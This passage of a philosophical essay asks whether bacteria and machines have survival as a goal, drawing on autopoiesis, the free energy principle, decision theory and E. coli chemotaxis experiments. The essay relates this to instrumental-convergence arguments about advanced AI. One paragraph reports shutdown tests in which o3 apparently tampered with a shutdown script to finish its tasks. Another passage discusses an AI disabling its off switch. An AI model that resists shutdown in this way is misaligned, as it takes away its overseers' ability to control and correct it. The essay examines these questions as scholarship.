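The remaining argument is that an organism's stake in surviving is its own, whereas a machine's comes from someone else. Barandiaran and Egbert point out that whether a coffee machine is broken depends on what people want from it, and that the same object can be broken for one purpose and fine for another. The biologist Johannes Jaeger similarly argued in *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) that living systems manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, while an algorithm gets its target function from an external agent.

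As a claim about where goals come from, this has the weakness noted earlier, because human preferences also have an outside source. Nave's version is about physical dependence. She compares a bacterium with the control centre that keeps Britain's electricity grid at a constant 400 kilovolts. The centre forecasts demand, adjusts prices and calls on reserve power stations. It depends on its own success in a weak sense, because it would stop if a blackout outlasted its backup generators. But it would run again once someone restored the supply, since its chips and wires don't fall apart without current. A bacterium's structure breaks down if it goes without energy for too long, so restoring the energy can't restart it.

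From this Nave concludes that only systems that have to rebuild themselves "have their own existence as the goal of their operations". Her later book on the subject, *A Drive to Survive* (2025), mainly criticises the free energy principle, which treats survival as a kind of stability. According to New Books Network's *Kathryn Nave, "A Drive to Survive"*, she argues that organisms differ from merely complex systems because they are inherently unstable and continually produce themselves.

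By this test the foraging robot is like the control centre. Bacterial spores are a harder case, because they too can lie idle for a very long time. A defender could reply that a spore's parts also decay, but more slowly, and that an active cell built the spore to get through a bad period. That seems reasonable, but it makes the need for constant activity a matter of degree.

A machine whose parts decayed unless it rebuilt them would meet Nave's condition even if someone had designed it.

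Of the four arguments, this one is based on the clearest physical difference between the bacterium and the robot, but it is less clear what that difference shows about goals. Although the robot loses nothing permanent when its battery runs down, it still chooses whatever it expects to keep it working longest, and decision theory doesn't require an agent to have anything to lose. The difference is in what happens to each system when it fails, which can be fully described without mentioning how either system chooses.

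### Disagreement over the word "goal"

Some defenders of the second view still describe survival as a goal. Nave calls an organism's existence its goal, as Jonas did, and Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, quotes Moreno and Mossio describing the maintenance of the whole organisation as a "naturalized goal". Maturana and the early Varela, however, came close to saying that an organism has a norm of persistence and no goal of surviving, and Barandiaran and Egbert mostly speak of norms.

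Nave holds that the bacterium has its own existence as a goal and that a machine like the robot does not, because any goal found in such a machine belongs to the people who built it or use it. A decision theorist reaches almost the opposite verdict, that the robot clearly has survival as its final goal and the bacterium is the doubtful case.

The two sides mean different things by "goal". Nave claims that a bacterium's activity keeps it in existence and that its existence is what makes it active. She doesn't claim that it compares futures, and she thinks it probably lacks the flexibility and self-modelling it would need to care whether it survives. Nave's sense of "goal" is too weak for the arguments about instrumental convergence, which start from an agent that selects actions by how well they serve its final goal. Someone who accepts her thesis would therefore need separate evidence that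 the bacterium selects actions in this way before inferring that it will gather resources or resist interference as a means to surviving.

### Chemical cycles and missing beneficiaries

García-Valdecasas argues that the definitions are too broad. An autocatalytic set is a group of chemicals that promote one another's production. For example, molecule A might speed up the production of B, B the production of C, and C the production of A. The set produces and regenerates itself and has a kind of unity, so it seems to satisfy the definition of autopoiesis. But nothing benefits from it, because the cycle only yields more molecules of each type, and these aren't better off for having been made.

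Maturana and Varela answered that an autocatalytic set doesn't produce its own boundary and needs a container, such as a test tube, whereas a cell makes its own membrane. García-Valdecasas finds this answer arbitrary, because Varela also said that a definition of life should concern processes and not materials. If so, it's hard to see why a membrane should be essential.

Barandiaran and Egbert's model faces the same objection, since the metabolism it describes is a single autocatalytic reaction whose equation includes no membrane. They concede that one such reaction isn't enough for biological individuality and say they are modelling only norms. But if the reaction has norms without being an individual, it isn't obvious whose norms they are.

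Nave can give a better answer, because closure of constraints is a more demanding condition than autopoiesis. It requires structures that decay, channel energy, and use that energy to rebuild one another. A chemical cycle that only runs toward equilibrium until its ingredients are gone doesn't meet this condition. The boundary is still not completely sharp. García-Valdecasas writes that Mossio and his colleague Leonardo Bich have accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that structures such as whirlpools and flames might count as non-living cases of self-determination.

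García-Valdecasas also objects that closure doesn't specify a beneficiary. To say that a process has a purpose is to say that it is good for someone or something, and a list of mutually dependent constraints doesn't identify the beneficiary. The natural reply is that the whole system benefits. Each constraint exists only because the others maintain it, so there is a definite thing that their joint activity keeps going. García-Valdecasas thinks the theory's defenders assume this without arguing for it. The reply identifies what persists but doesn't show that persisting is a benefit, which is the same gap as in the argument from Kant.

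To fill the gap, García-Valdecasas uses the autogen, a hypothetical structure devised by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. It consists of an autocatalytic set and a virus-like shell, which assembles itself from a by-product of the set. Left alone, the set's chemical reactions would use up their ingredients, but the shell closes around the molecules and stops the reactions. If something breaks the shell open, the reactions start again and rebuild it. García-Valdecasas argues that the reactions and the shell's assembly restrain each other in a way that preserves the whole, and that this whole is the beneficiary.

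This amends the second view, since García-Valdecasas also thinks that organisms have real purposes that artefacts and ordinary chemical reactions lack. But the change doesn't fit well with Nave's account. A closed autogen is inert and can stay that way indefinitely until something breaks it, so by her standard it resembles the idle steam engine more than the cell. Defenders of the view agree that living things differ in kind from machines but would place the boundary differently.

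### Failing without dying

Fulda compares the organisational account, which is based on closure, with an ecological account associated with the philosopher Denis Walsh. On the ecological account, one identifies goals from behaviour. A system has a goal if it tends to reach some end-state across a range of conditions by changing what it does. For example, a cheetah is chasing a gazelle if it would have turned whichever way the gazelle turned. The details of its muscles and nerves don't matter, so an amoeba hunting its prey by entirely different means can have the same kind of goal.

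Fulda makes two objections to the organisational account. The first is that it explains the wrong thing. On this account, a bacterium's swimming helps to maintain the bacterium, which in turn makes more swimming possible. This causal loop doesn't explain what the bacterium would have done if the sugar had been somewhere else. To explain an action by its goal, one has to say that the circumstances called for this action and that different circumstances would have called for another.

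The second objection is that organisms often fail at things without dying. An animal that tries to eat an insect and misses has failed to achieve a goal, but it continues to exist. If the only norm is to persist, it has not violated any norm.

The normative field is a partial answer to the second objection. An animal that misses a meal has smaller reserves, so it may need more food, and sooner. Failure can therefore come in degrees and still be failure by the standard of persistence. But this answer works only for goals that bear on survival. An animal that uses up its reserves to produce offspring moves closer to death, so by this standard it is acting against its norm, even though reproducing is one of the things organisms do most reliably.

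Fulda suggests how the account's defenders could reply to the first objection. They could accept that they explain purposes in terms of causes, but say that this differs from reducing an organism to its mechanisms. They could add that no scientific analysis satisfies every demand one might make of it.

The ecological account also has a weakness. It leaves an agent's physical make-up unexamined, so it doesn't sharply distinguish systems that have goals from systems that don't. Fulda therefore proposes combining the two accounts, using behaviour to establish that an organism is pursuing a goal and closure of constraints to explain how this is physically possible.

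This would keep part of each of the first two views. A bacterium swimming up a glucose gradient would have nourishment as a goal because of how it behaves, as the first view holds, and closure would explain why that goal belongs to the bacterium and not to an observer. But the combination doesn't establish that the bacterium also has survival as a goal. By the ecological standard, that depends on what the bacterium does when finding food and staying alive require different actions.

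## The view that persistence describes what lasts and is no one's goal

Defenders of the deflationary view think that explaining why a bacterium maintains itself doesn't require attributing a goal or a norm to it. Things that fail to maintain themselves soon disappear, so most of the things left to study are ones that succeed. On this view, saying that *E. coli* aims to survive is only a misleading way of saying that it is the sort of thing that lasts.

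Nietzsche made a similar point in *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886). In section 13, he warned physiologists against treating self-preservation as the basic drive of living things, a mistake he blamed on Spinoza's inconsistency about purposes. He considered self-preservation only an indirect and very frequent result of another drive, the will to power. The modern view also treats survival as a result, but attributes it to selection instead of a drive.

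### Selection without goals

Suppose a pond contains 1,000 fragile droplets, each with a 50% chance of breaking up every hour, and 1,000 sturdy ones, each with a 10% chance. The average chance is 30%. Ten hours later, about 1 fragile droplet and 349 sturdy ones remain, and the average has fallen to about 10%. An observer arriving then would find droplets that seem good at surviving, although none has changed or done anything to protect itself.

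The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby applied this thought to organisms in 1962, in a passage that Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer quote in *Laying down a forking path* (2022). Ashby imagined a large system with fixed laws that runs until it settles into a small fraction of its possible states. The forms that remain will be unusually good at surviving the changes those laws produce. If we call one part of the system "organism" and the rest "environment", the organism will seem to withstand whatever the environment does to it.

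The selection argument shows that persistence alone is poor evidence of a goal, but not that lasting things have no goals. If the pond had also contained foraging robots that steered away from danger, many of them would have survived too, by comparing possible futures. Selection filters things by what they do, whatever mechanism makes them do it. To go further, a defender of the view needs a way to describe what lasting things do without assuming anything about goals.

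### The free energy principle

The free energy principle is the best-known attempt at such a description. The neuroscientist Karl Friston first proposed it as a theory of the brain, then extended it to living things and later to anything that lasts. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask, "if things exist, what must they do?" Many theories in biology are instead about what things must do in order to exist.

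The argument starts with a system whose state changes over time. Part of the change is regular and depends on the system's present state, and the rest is random. The next assumption is that the system keeps returning to certain characteristic states. In the long run, the share of time it spends in each state stops changing, which gives each state a fixed probability p. The surprisal of a state is −ln p, so rare states have high surprisal. Bogotá's *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?* gives the example of a human body at 45°C, which has high surprisal because people at that temperature usually die.

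Friston and colleagues derive from these assumptions that, apart from a correction term, the regular part of the motion consists of a circulation among states of equal surprisal and a descent from higher surprisal to lower.

For example, suppose a marble sits in a curved trough of syrup. Random shaking moves the marble around, while the slope pulls it back toward the lowest point. When it is *x* centimetres from that point, it rolls back at 0.5*x* centimetres per second. With the right amount of shaking, its position over time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. Its surprisal is then *x*²/8 plus a constant, which rises at a rate of *x*/4 per centimetre. At 6 centimetres, that rate is 1.5 and the marble rolls back at 3 centimetres per second. The marble's speed is always twice the rate, so we can describe it exactly as moving to reduce its surprisal.

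To describe a system as drawing inferences about its surroundings, Friston adds a boundary called a Markov blanket. This is a set of states through which the inside and the outside affect each other, such that anyone who knew the boundary's state would learn nothing more about the outside by looking inside. In Bogotá's toy model of *Euglena*, a single-celled organism, the outer membrane receives influences from outside and the whip-like flagella act on the surroundings. The cell's internal states then count as encoding a guess about those surroundings. Variational free energy combines the quality of this guess with surprisal:

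free energy = surprisal + the distance between the guess and the best available guess

The distance is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprisal, and a system that keeps its free energy low keeps its surprisal low too. It can lower its free energy through perception, which in this theory means improving the guess, or through action, which means changing its surroundings to fit the guess.

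### Why "as if" matters

*Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) says that a system with such a boundary "will appear to" model its world and act on it to preserve itself. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2024) explains the qualification. A thing can conform to the principle without literally inferring anything, and the paper calls the inference a "useful explanatory fiction". It also reverses the usual explanation of persistence by saying that a thing is stable because it persists.

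We worked out the marble's surprisal from a record of where it tends to be, so observing that it moves toward unsurprising places doesn't explain why it moves. A survival agent's behaviour follows from a utility function that its programmer wrote, whereas we derive the marble's function from its behaviour. If we reshaped the trough, we would have to assign the marble a different "preference". Friston and colleagues accept that the principle, as mathematics, can't be refuted. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which contains no instructions for throwing a ball but can be used to simulate a particular throw.

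Free energy can also serve as a real objective. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026), a proposal for building AI out of many small interacting units, contrasts its design with agents programmed to minimise free energy instead of maximising reward. No one programs the proposed units to minimise anything. Units that happen to keep their free energy low persist, and the others vanish. Both kinds of system can be described as minimising free energy, but only the programmed agents must represent it as an objective. We therefore can't tell from that description which kind of system a bacterium is.

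It also gives "survive" an unusual meaning. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* (Allen and Friston, 2018) describes living as revisiting certain characteristic states over time. A system survives in this sense if its statistics stay the same, meaning it keeps spending about the same share of its time in each state. (This is also one answer to the objection that a surprise-minimiser should sit in an empty dark room, because being in one would be unusual for most animals.) By this definition, the foraging robot survives while it roams and recharges in its usual proportions. But if it tips into a ditch and breaks, the wreck's statistics soon become very steady too. Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated metabolism likewise had two stable outcomes, one living and one dead, and the principle describes both equally well.

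Ring and Orseau's survival agent, even stuck in a ditch, would score a point at every step as long as its code was intact, no matter how much its statistics had changed. Proving that lasting things keep their statistics therefore does not prove that they behave like survival agents.

Friston and colleagues sometimes describe the principle in stronger terms, as a "normative account" of how systems organise themselves. But the standard is how well a system fits its own characteristic states, and the wreck meets it as well as the working robot does. A defender of the deflationary view can accept a standard this weak, because it doesn't imply that continuing to exist is better for anything.

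### Crystals and caterpillars

Di Paolo and colleagues, who work in the enactive tradition that grew out of autopoiesis, object to claims that the free energy principle captures what autopoiesis describes. A crystal that forms in a saturated solution organises itself, holds together and persists, but once formed it doesn't keep rebuilding the processes that produced it. They argue that the stability in Friston's mathematics is of this general kind, because the mathematics assumes a boundary that nothing has to produce, and a system that has reached its steady state doesn't need to regenerate itself.

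Their deeper objection is that organisms can survive by changing. A cell that adapts, in Di Paolo's sense, avoids danger by altering its own workings or its relation to its surroundings. This changes how the cell responds from then on, and sometimes which variables we need to describe it. Di Paolo and colleagues mention metamorphosis, and infants who go from crawling to walking. A caterpillar has no wings, so its statistics include no probabilities for wing positions. If surviving meant keeping the same statistics, a caterpillar that became a butterfly would have failed to survive.

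A defender could treat the insect's whole life as one long steady pattern with several phases. Di Paolo and colleagues reply that this might work for switches between familiar routines, but not for a person learning to drive. If every change were a phase of one steady pattern, everything people do would be statistically routine. The defender could instead say that each steady pattern is temporary, but then the principle doesn't explain what happens during the transitions. Di Paolo and colleagues present these as tensions that a later version of the principle might resolve.

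Bogotá gives two replies. One is that a newer version of the principle assigns probabilities to whole paths through time and not to states, so the system never has to settle into a steady state. An organism can then keep changing while it retains a recognisable structure. This answers the complaint about steady states, but it isn't clear that it answers the one about new variables. In Friston and colleagues' equations, the regular part of the motion depends on the system's present state and not on the time. A path can vary widely, but the set of variables and the law it follows stay fixed.

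The other reply is that the principle was never a definition of life. Bogotá regards a Markov blanket as part of a scientist's model, not something an organism produces. A biologist first has to identify the organism by its self-production, and can then model it as if it minimised free energy. This reply largely accepts the point about crystals. The principle can apply to both a crystal and a cell, because biologists use self-production to identify which is alive.

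This defence makes the principle harder to use against goals. According to Bogotá, organisms literally find things in their surroundings good or bad for them, and the principle merely models this. If the principle is compatible with that claim, it can't refute it. Supporters of the deflationary view can use the principle to prove that we can describe lasting things without mentioning goals, but not that those things have no goals.

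### Upkeep without decisions

The principle covers things that last because they repair themselves and things that last because little disturbs them. An argument from constructor theory deals only with repair. Constructor theory, developed by David Deutsch and Chiara Marletto, is an approach to physics based on working out which transformations the laws of nature allow. A constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again, as a catalyst can.

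In this argument, upkeep is the task of turning a worn system and some resources into a restored system and some waste. Marletto's work on life implies that anything able to do this accurately and repeatedly must contain a stored recipe, copy it in discrete units, take in resources and expel waste. In *E. coli*, the recipe is its DNA, and the resources include sugar.

Whatever does the repairs will also wear out. Suppose a cell's repair machinery can carry out 1,000 repairs before it fails. For the cell to last longer than that, something in it must shield, fix or replace the machinery. The copying machinery must also be able to tell the recipe's symbols apart perfectly, so the recipe can't be written in unknown quantum states, because physics doesn't allow exact copies of those.

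These requirements resemble three of the usual convergent instrumental goals: self-preservation, keeping one's goals and acquiring resources. But the argument for them involves no preferences, beliefs or choices. A bacterium, a self-repairing ecosystem and an advanced AI might all meet them. The argument doesn't show whether any of these systems would conclude that resisting interference was its best policy, because that requires a further theory of how the system selects its actions.

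Constructor theory is disputed, partly because it isn't clear what new predictions would test it. But the conclusion doesn't depend heavily on the theory, since few people would deny that a thing that wears out needs materials and some way of repairing its repair machinery in order to last. The argument shows that if a system lasts by upkeep, it has these features. It doesn't imply that a system without them will try to acquire them.

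Bacteria also fit the usual list of instrumental goals only loosely. Omohundro's systems protect their goals because they foresee the consequences of losing them, whereas a bacterium copies whatever is in its DNA, including newly acquired genes such as those for digesting lactose.

One proposed refinement is to count the different futures that each system must keep open after every repair. This might separate a simple repair loop from a flexible one that meets the same requirements. But a system can keep many futures open without comparing them, so a high count wouldn't show that it plans.

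### A "final goal" that isn't a goal

In *There is only one goal or drive*, Freestone states the deflationary view in terms of instrumental convergence. Freestone calls self-perpetuation the "final goal" of living things and treats all their other apparent goals as instrumental to it, but denies that even survival is a goal in the full sense. Systems that are better at perpetuating themselves tend to remain, and people see a purpose in this because they evolved to see purposes in moving things.

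Freestone's main example is *Aliivibrio fischeri*, a bacterium that lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. The squid supplies the bacteria with sugar, and they produce a glow that matches the night sky and hides the squid's silhouette from predators below. Each bacterium constantly releases a signalling molecule. In open water the molecule drifts away, but inside the crowded light organ it builds up until it triggers a detector protein, which switches on the genes for producing light. The bacteria glow in the right place without knowing where they are or why it matters. According to Freestone, this arrangement exists because it kept the bacteria's ancestors fed and their genes copied.

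This is good evidence that selection can produce behaviour that looks purposeful. It is weaker evidence that self-perpetuation is the one final goal, even in Freestone's loose sense. Freestone argues that a thing can perpetuate itself without doing anything else but can't achieve anything else unless it lasts long enough. But, as with the argument from Kant, a precondition of other goals needn't itself be a final goal. Goals also differ in how long they require an agent to survive. A robot built to press one button has to last only until it has pressed it.

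It is also unclear what perpetuates itself. Freestone says it is the body within a lifetime and the genes in the long run. These can conflict, as when an animal exhausts itself to produce offspring. Selection then favours the genes that last, so the argument doesn't even predict that individual organisms will behave as if their own survival mattered most. Freestone accepts other exceptions too, since parasites can kill the hosts they depend on and almost every species has died out.

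Unlike Bostrom, Freestone concludes that an AI that manages someone's diary would become dangerous only if its work contributed to its own survival, because only then would selection favour versions that protect themselves. The shutdown tests described earlier count against this as a general rule. If Chin is right that o3 tampered with the script to finish its maths problems, the model protected itself to complete a task that did nothing to help it survive.

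### Structure and planning

On the deflationary view, we should expect anything that has lasted a long time in harsh conditions to have a self-protective structure. It will probably have barriers, repair processes and a supply of energy, and it may take in more resources as it grows. Even a fire does some of this. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, points out that a fire, once started, drives itself and can burn larger pieces of wood as it gets hotter. Kiefer uses the example to argue that living things have real desires, which is not a deflationary conclusion. A fire does not, however, anticipate obstacles such as firebreaks and change course to avoid them.

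Planned self-protection requires more than persistence, and *Carving teleology at its joints* (Beni and Friston, 2024) uses the free energy principle itself to explain the difference. A cup of tea that cools to room temperature moves toward an end state, and so in a sense does evolution, but neither models what its actions would lead to. A person who adds cold milk because she expects the tea to burn her tongue does. On this account, she can have goals, unlike the weather. It describes her as minimising the free energy she expects under each possible action, while the tea can only reduce its free energy at the present moment.

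The difference is clearest when a threat is new. Selection produces defences against dangers that killed earlier members of a lineage. When a population of *E. coli* meets an unfamiliar antibiotic, most of the cells may die, and resistance spreads because a few mutants happened to have it. No cell needs to foresee the drug. A planner could avoid a danger that none of its predecessors had met, if it could predict the danger's effects. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments are about planners. A machine that had merely lasted might repair damage quickly but do nothing about a newly installed off switch.

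## Whether behaving as if one maximises survival is enough to have that goal

People who think a bacterium has survival as a final goal usually point to its behaviour. It feeds, repairs itself and swims away from poisons, much as it would if it wanted to go on living. Decision theory seems to support them, because economists and philosophers routinely infer what people value from their choices.

### What a representation theorem shows

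The inference from behaviour to goal relies on representation theorems. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one in the second edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1947). It concerns an agent that ranks gambles with known probabilities. The ranking must be complete and transitive and meet two further conditions.

- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good for it as B.
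- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

Any ranking that meets all four conditions matches the expected values of some utility function, which is unique except for its zero point and unit.

An observer could use this to work out the foraging robot's utility function without reading its program. Suppose the robot is indifferent between a certain 10 steps and a gamble with a 4/9 chance of 20 steps and a 5/9 chance of 2. If we assign 2 steps a utility of 0 and 20 steps a utility of 1, then 10 steps must have a utility of 4/9. Ten is also 4/9 of the way from 2 to 20, so on this evidence the robot values each extra step equally, which is how its programmer scored the steps.

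Leonard Savage did not assume that the probabilities were known in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He started from preferences between actions whose results depend on facts the agent is unsure of, and derived both a utility function and probabilities from them. An observer who uses Savage's theorem therefore attributes both beliefs and goals to the agent.

Both theorems derive utilities from preferences. They show that we can describe certain choices as maximising expected utility, but they don't show what produces those choices. They also assume that the agent has a ranking of possible gambles. A bacterium never faces most of these gambles, and it's hard to say what its ranking of them would consist in.

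### A candle that maximises utility

A more serious problem is that everything a thing could do maximises some utility function. Suppose a candle burns for four hours and goes out. It maximises the function that gives 1 to that exact history and 0 to every other. If it had gone out after a minute, it would have maximised a different function, defined in the same way. A more detailed version also covers what a thing would have done in other circumstances. After any history, it gives 1 to the action the thing would take and 0 to every other action.

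The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this construction against a common argument about advanced AI. According to that argument, an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility will sometimes pass up an option that is better by its own standards. A very capable agent wouldn't do this, so it will maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals and gather resources. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates Shah's objection as two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. Maximising some utility function therefore doesn't make a system goal-directed. One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts the point, since an agent could always have ranked its actual history above every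 other.

Requiring preferences to be transitive doesn't help to rule out systems that only behave as if they had a goal. If a bacterium swims from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, an observer can still call its preferences consistent by treating the return to A as a different option because it comes later. If outcomes are whole histories, no behaviour can reveal an inconsistency.

The *Comment* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. One way to understand such a force is that an agent that already cares about some outcomes has a reason to change inconsistent habits that prevent them, so the goal-directed part of its behaviour may gradually replace the rest. Another reply to Shah is that training and natural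 selection both favour behaviour based on its outcomes, so they tend to eliminate creatures that run in circles and waste energy, even though some utility function over histories ranks running in circles highest.

Neither reply shows that a bacterium has a goal. The first assumes that the agent already cares about something, which is the point in dispute. The second explains why organisms rarely behave like the twitching robot, but selection can favour a reflex as easily as a plan. Shah's argument is weaker against the claim that the foraging robot has a goal, because he expected that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, and this robot has one.

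The candle example also suggests a better argument. The candle's utility function is as long as its history, and nobody could have written it down before the candle burned. The goal "survive" is short, and it lets us make predictions that could fail. Saying that a bacterium acts to survive therefore isn't trivial, provided we decide in advance what counts as surviving.

### What else a goal might require

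For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, having a goal means behaving in a way that we can usefully predict by attributing that goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe two of his strategies for prediction. With the physical stance, we predict a thing's behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of. With the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever serves its desires, given its beliefs.

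Their examples show how the stances compare. A thrown stone follows a parabola, and supposing that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain that shape. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short.

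By Dennett's standard, the bacterium has survival as a goal if assuming so predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that on this standard goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Several interpretations of one system can each predict well in their own setting, so a measurement shows how well a model fits the system rather than a property of the system itself. Dennett's followers could accept this, but the arguments about instrumental convergence concern situations that nobody has observed yet, such as an AI's first chance to disable its off switch. A description that has fitted so far supports those arguments only if it will also fit in those situations.

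A more demanding view is that a goal requires a represented objective. This would explain why an agent's behaviour carries over to new situations, since the agent consults the same objective in each. The robot has such an objective, but in other systems one can be hard to find. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals aren't directly encoded, but they allow that the classifiers may have been at fault. The networks also only sorted points into groups, so they are weak evidence about agents. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a more relevant study of mice, in which neurons tracked an animal's progress through a task, and take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing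 it.

On a third position, a goal requires flexible pursuit by the whole system. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, list three minimal requirements:

1. The system starts an action in relation to the goal.
2. It compensates for disturbances or switches to another strategy.
3. It ends the action in a way that makes sense given the goal, by registering success and moving on, by persisting, or by giving up coherently.

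The foraging robot does all this when it sets off for a charging point, steers around a rock and stops once it has plugged itself in.

Desmond (2023), in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, sets a stricter condition for agency. Inherited goals must leave the choice open, and the organism itself must weigh several goals and settle on an action. If natural selection has settled in advance how an organism will respond to each kind of stimulus, then on this view the organism is no more the cause of its behaviour than a robot lawnmower is of its own. The foraging robot seems to fail this condition, because it has one goal and a rule that settles almost every choice, yet its final goal is clear. Desmond's condition therefore seems better suited to explaining when behaviour is an organism's own than when a system has a goal.

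### Three tests

On each of these positions, it matters how a system behaves when circumstances change. A system whose goal is survival and a system whose habits usually keep it alive may behave the same way in familiar surroundings, but they should differ in three kinds of case.

- A new threat. Habits protect a system from dangers like those that shaped them. A survival agent avoids anything that it can tell is dangerous, including a pit that someone dug yesterday.
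- A habit that has become harmful. Barandiaran and Rama compare a habit to a riverbed, which water cuts deeper as it flows and which then channels more water. A habit can strengthen itself in this way even when it harms the animal. A survival agent would drop it once it had evidence of the harm.
- A trade-off between dangers. Suppose that food lies beyond a patch of poison, and that crossing the patch carries a 10% risk of death. A well-fed agent with a 2% risk of starving should stay where it is, while a hungry one with a 40% risk should cross. An agent that always put poison first would get the second case wrong.

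A system can fail these tests because it is ignorant or incapable, and still have the goal. For example, the foraging robot would drive into a ditch that was missing from its map even if its goal were survival. But if every failure can be explained by attributing another false belief to the system, the claim that it has a survival goal becomes trivial again. To prevent this, we have to check separately what the system can detect and do. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a recent measure by Tom Everitt and colleagues that does this for language models. Everitt's team estimates a model's capabilities in controlled tasks, works out the best behaviour those capabilities allow, and compares it with what the model does.

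### What *E. coli* swims toward

In the 1960s, many biologists thought that bacteria steered by sensing the energy they got from food. If so, an *E. coli* cell would steer by something closely tied to its survival. The biochemist Julius Adler tested this idea in *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969), whose opening pages appear in Lecuit's lecture *Chemotaxis 1*.

Adler put a fine glass tube containing a dissolved chemical into a drop of swimming *E. coli*. After an hour at 30°C, he took the tube out, rinsed its outside and spread its contents on plates. The next day he counted the colonies that had grown to find out how many cells had swum into the tube.

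Some good foods didn't attract the cells. *E. coli* can grow with glycerol as its only source of carbon and energy, but the cells didn't respond to it. They swam strongly toward the amino acid serine but not toward pyruvate, even though they make pyruvate from serine and readily burn it. The cells still responded to attractants when pyruvate was present, so it wasn't interfering with their steering.

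Adler also tested two mutant strains that couldn't metabolise the sugar galactose. One had a mutation in each of the genes for three necessary enzymes, and the other lacked those genes. Both strains were still strongly attracted to galactose. He concluded that the cells detect the attractants themselves, using what he called chemoreceptors, and that extensive metabolism of a chemical is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to attract them.

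The attractants are therefore proxies, or signs that usually go with what is good for the cell. Proxies are central to some recent work on biological norms, according to which a very simple organism could follow a norm by using a gradient in its surroundings as a stand-in for value, as long as the organism itself puts the gradient to this use. It wouldn't need to represent survival, or any particular goal. Adler's results fit this account, and they are better evidence that *E. coli* cells pursue certain chemicals than that they pursue survival.

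The results are relevant to the test about harmful habits, but they don't settle it, because galactose was useless to the mutants rather than poisonous. The cells had also grown on another sugar, mannose, and had only an hour to change their behaviour. Adler showed that the attraction didn't depend on the cells being able to use the galactose. Barandiaran and Egbert noted that many species of bacteria adjust their movement to their metabolic state, so others may do better.

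*E. coli* handles some new threats better than others. Starvation, heat or acid can trigger its general stress response, so it has some protection against unfamiliar causes of familiar damage. But when a population meets an unfamiliar antibiotic, its survival may depend on a few mutants that happen to be resistant.

Bacteria combine opposing signals. In *Decision-Making in Bacteria* (1974), Adler and Wung-Wai Tso exposed *E. coli* to an attractant and a repellent together, and the cells responded to whichever was present at the more effective concentration. But a mechanism can add up signals without weighing them by their effects on survival. To pass the test about trade-offs, the cells would have to do both, for example by tolerating more of a harmful repellent when close to starving.

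### Dying for relatives

Some organisms do things that kill them. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal. Some strains of *E. coli* carry genes for toxins called colicins, and in many of these strains a cell has to burst to release its toxin. The colicin kills competing bacteria nearby but spares the cell's close relatives, which carry a gene for immunity.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 how selection can favour such behaviour. A gene for helping relatives tends to spread when

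r · b > c

where c is the reproduction that the helper gives up, b is the extra reproduction that its relatives gain, and r measures how closely they are related. For full siblings r is usually 1/2, so a helper that gives up two offspring must enable its siblings to have more than four extra. For genetically identical bacteria r is 1, and anything more than two is enough.

A cell whose only final goal was its own survival would not burst to help its relatives if it could avoid it. Some bacteria kill themselves when a virus infects them, which stops the virus from spreading to their neighbours. This is weaker evidence against such a goal, because the virus would usually have killed them soon anyway.

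A defender of the survival goal could say that the cell is really preserving its lineage. This fits the facts better, but it replaces the cell's own survival with a different goal. A cell that valued its lineage would have only an instrumental reason to preserve itself, and it would lose that reason whenever dying helped its relatives more than staying alive. The defender could instead treat survival as one of several goals. That is more plausible, but then the goal of survival can't explain everything the cell does.

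### Measuring goal-directedness

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's two stances into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. On one, it is a "device", which we describe by how it responds to its inputs. On the other, it is an "agent", which we describe by the utility function it optimises, perhaps with some errors. If the two explanations start out equally likely, then

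probability of agent = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over the possible agents, and D is the same for the possible devices.

The test compared two kinds of explanation for the movements of a triangle on a grid with walls and four balloons. One treated the triangle as a device that could react only to the square in front and to its own last move. The other treated it as an agent that wanted to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to one. The agent explanation was also favoured when the triangle took 66 steps on a journey that needed only 36, so a system can be quite inefficient and still count as an agent.

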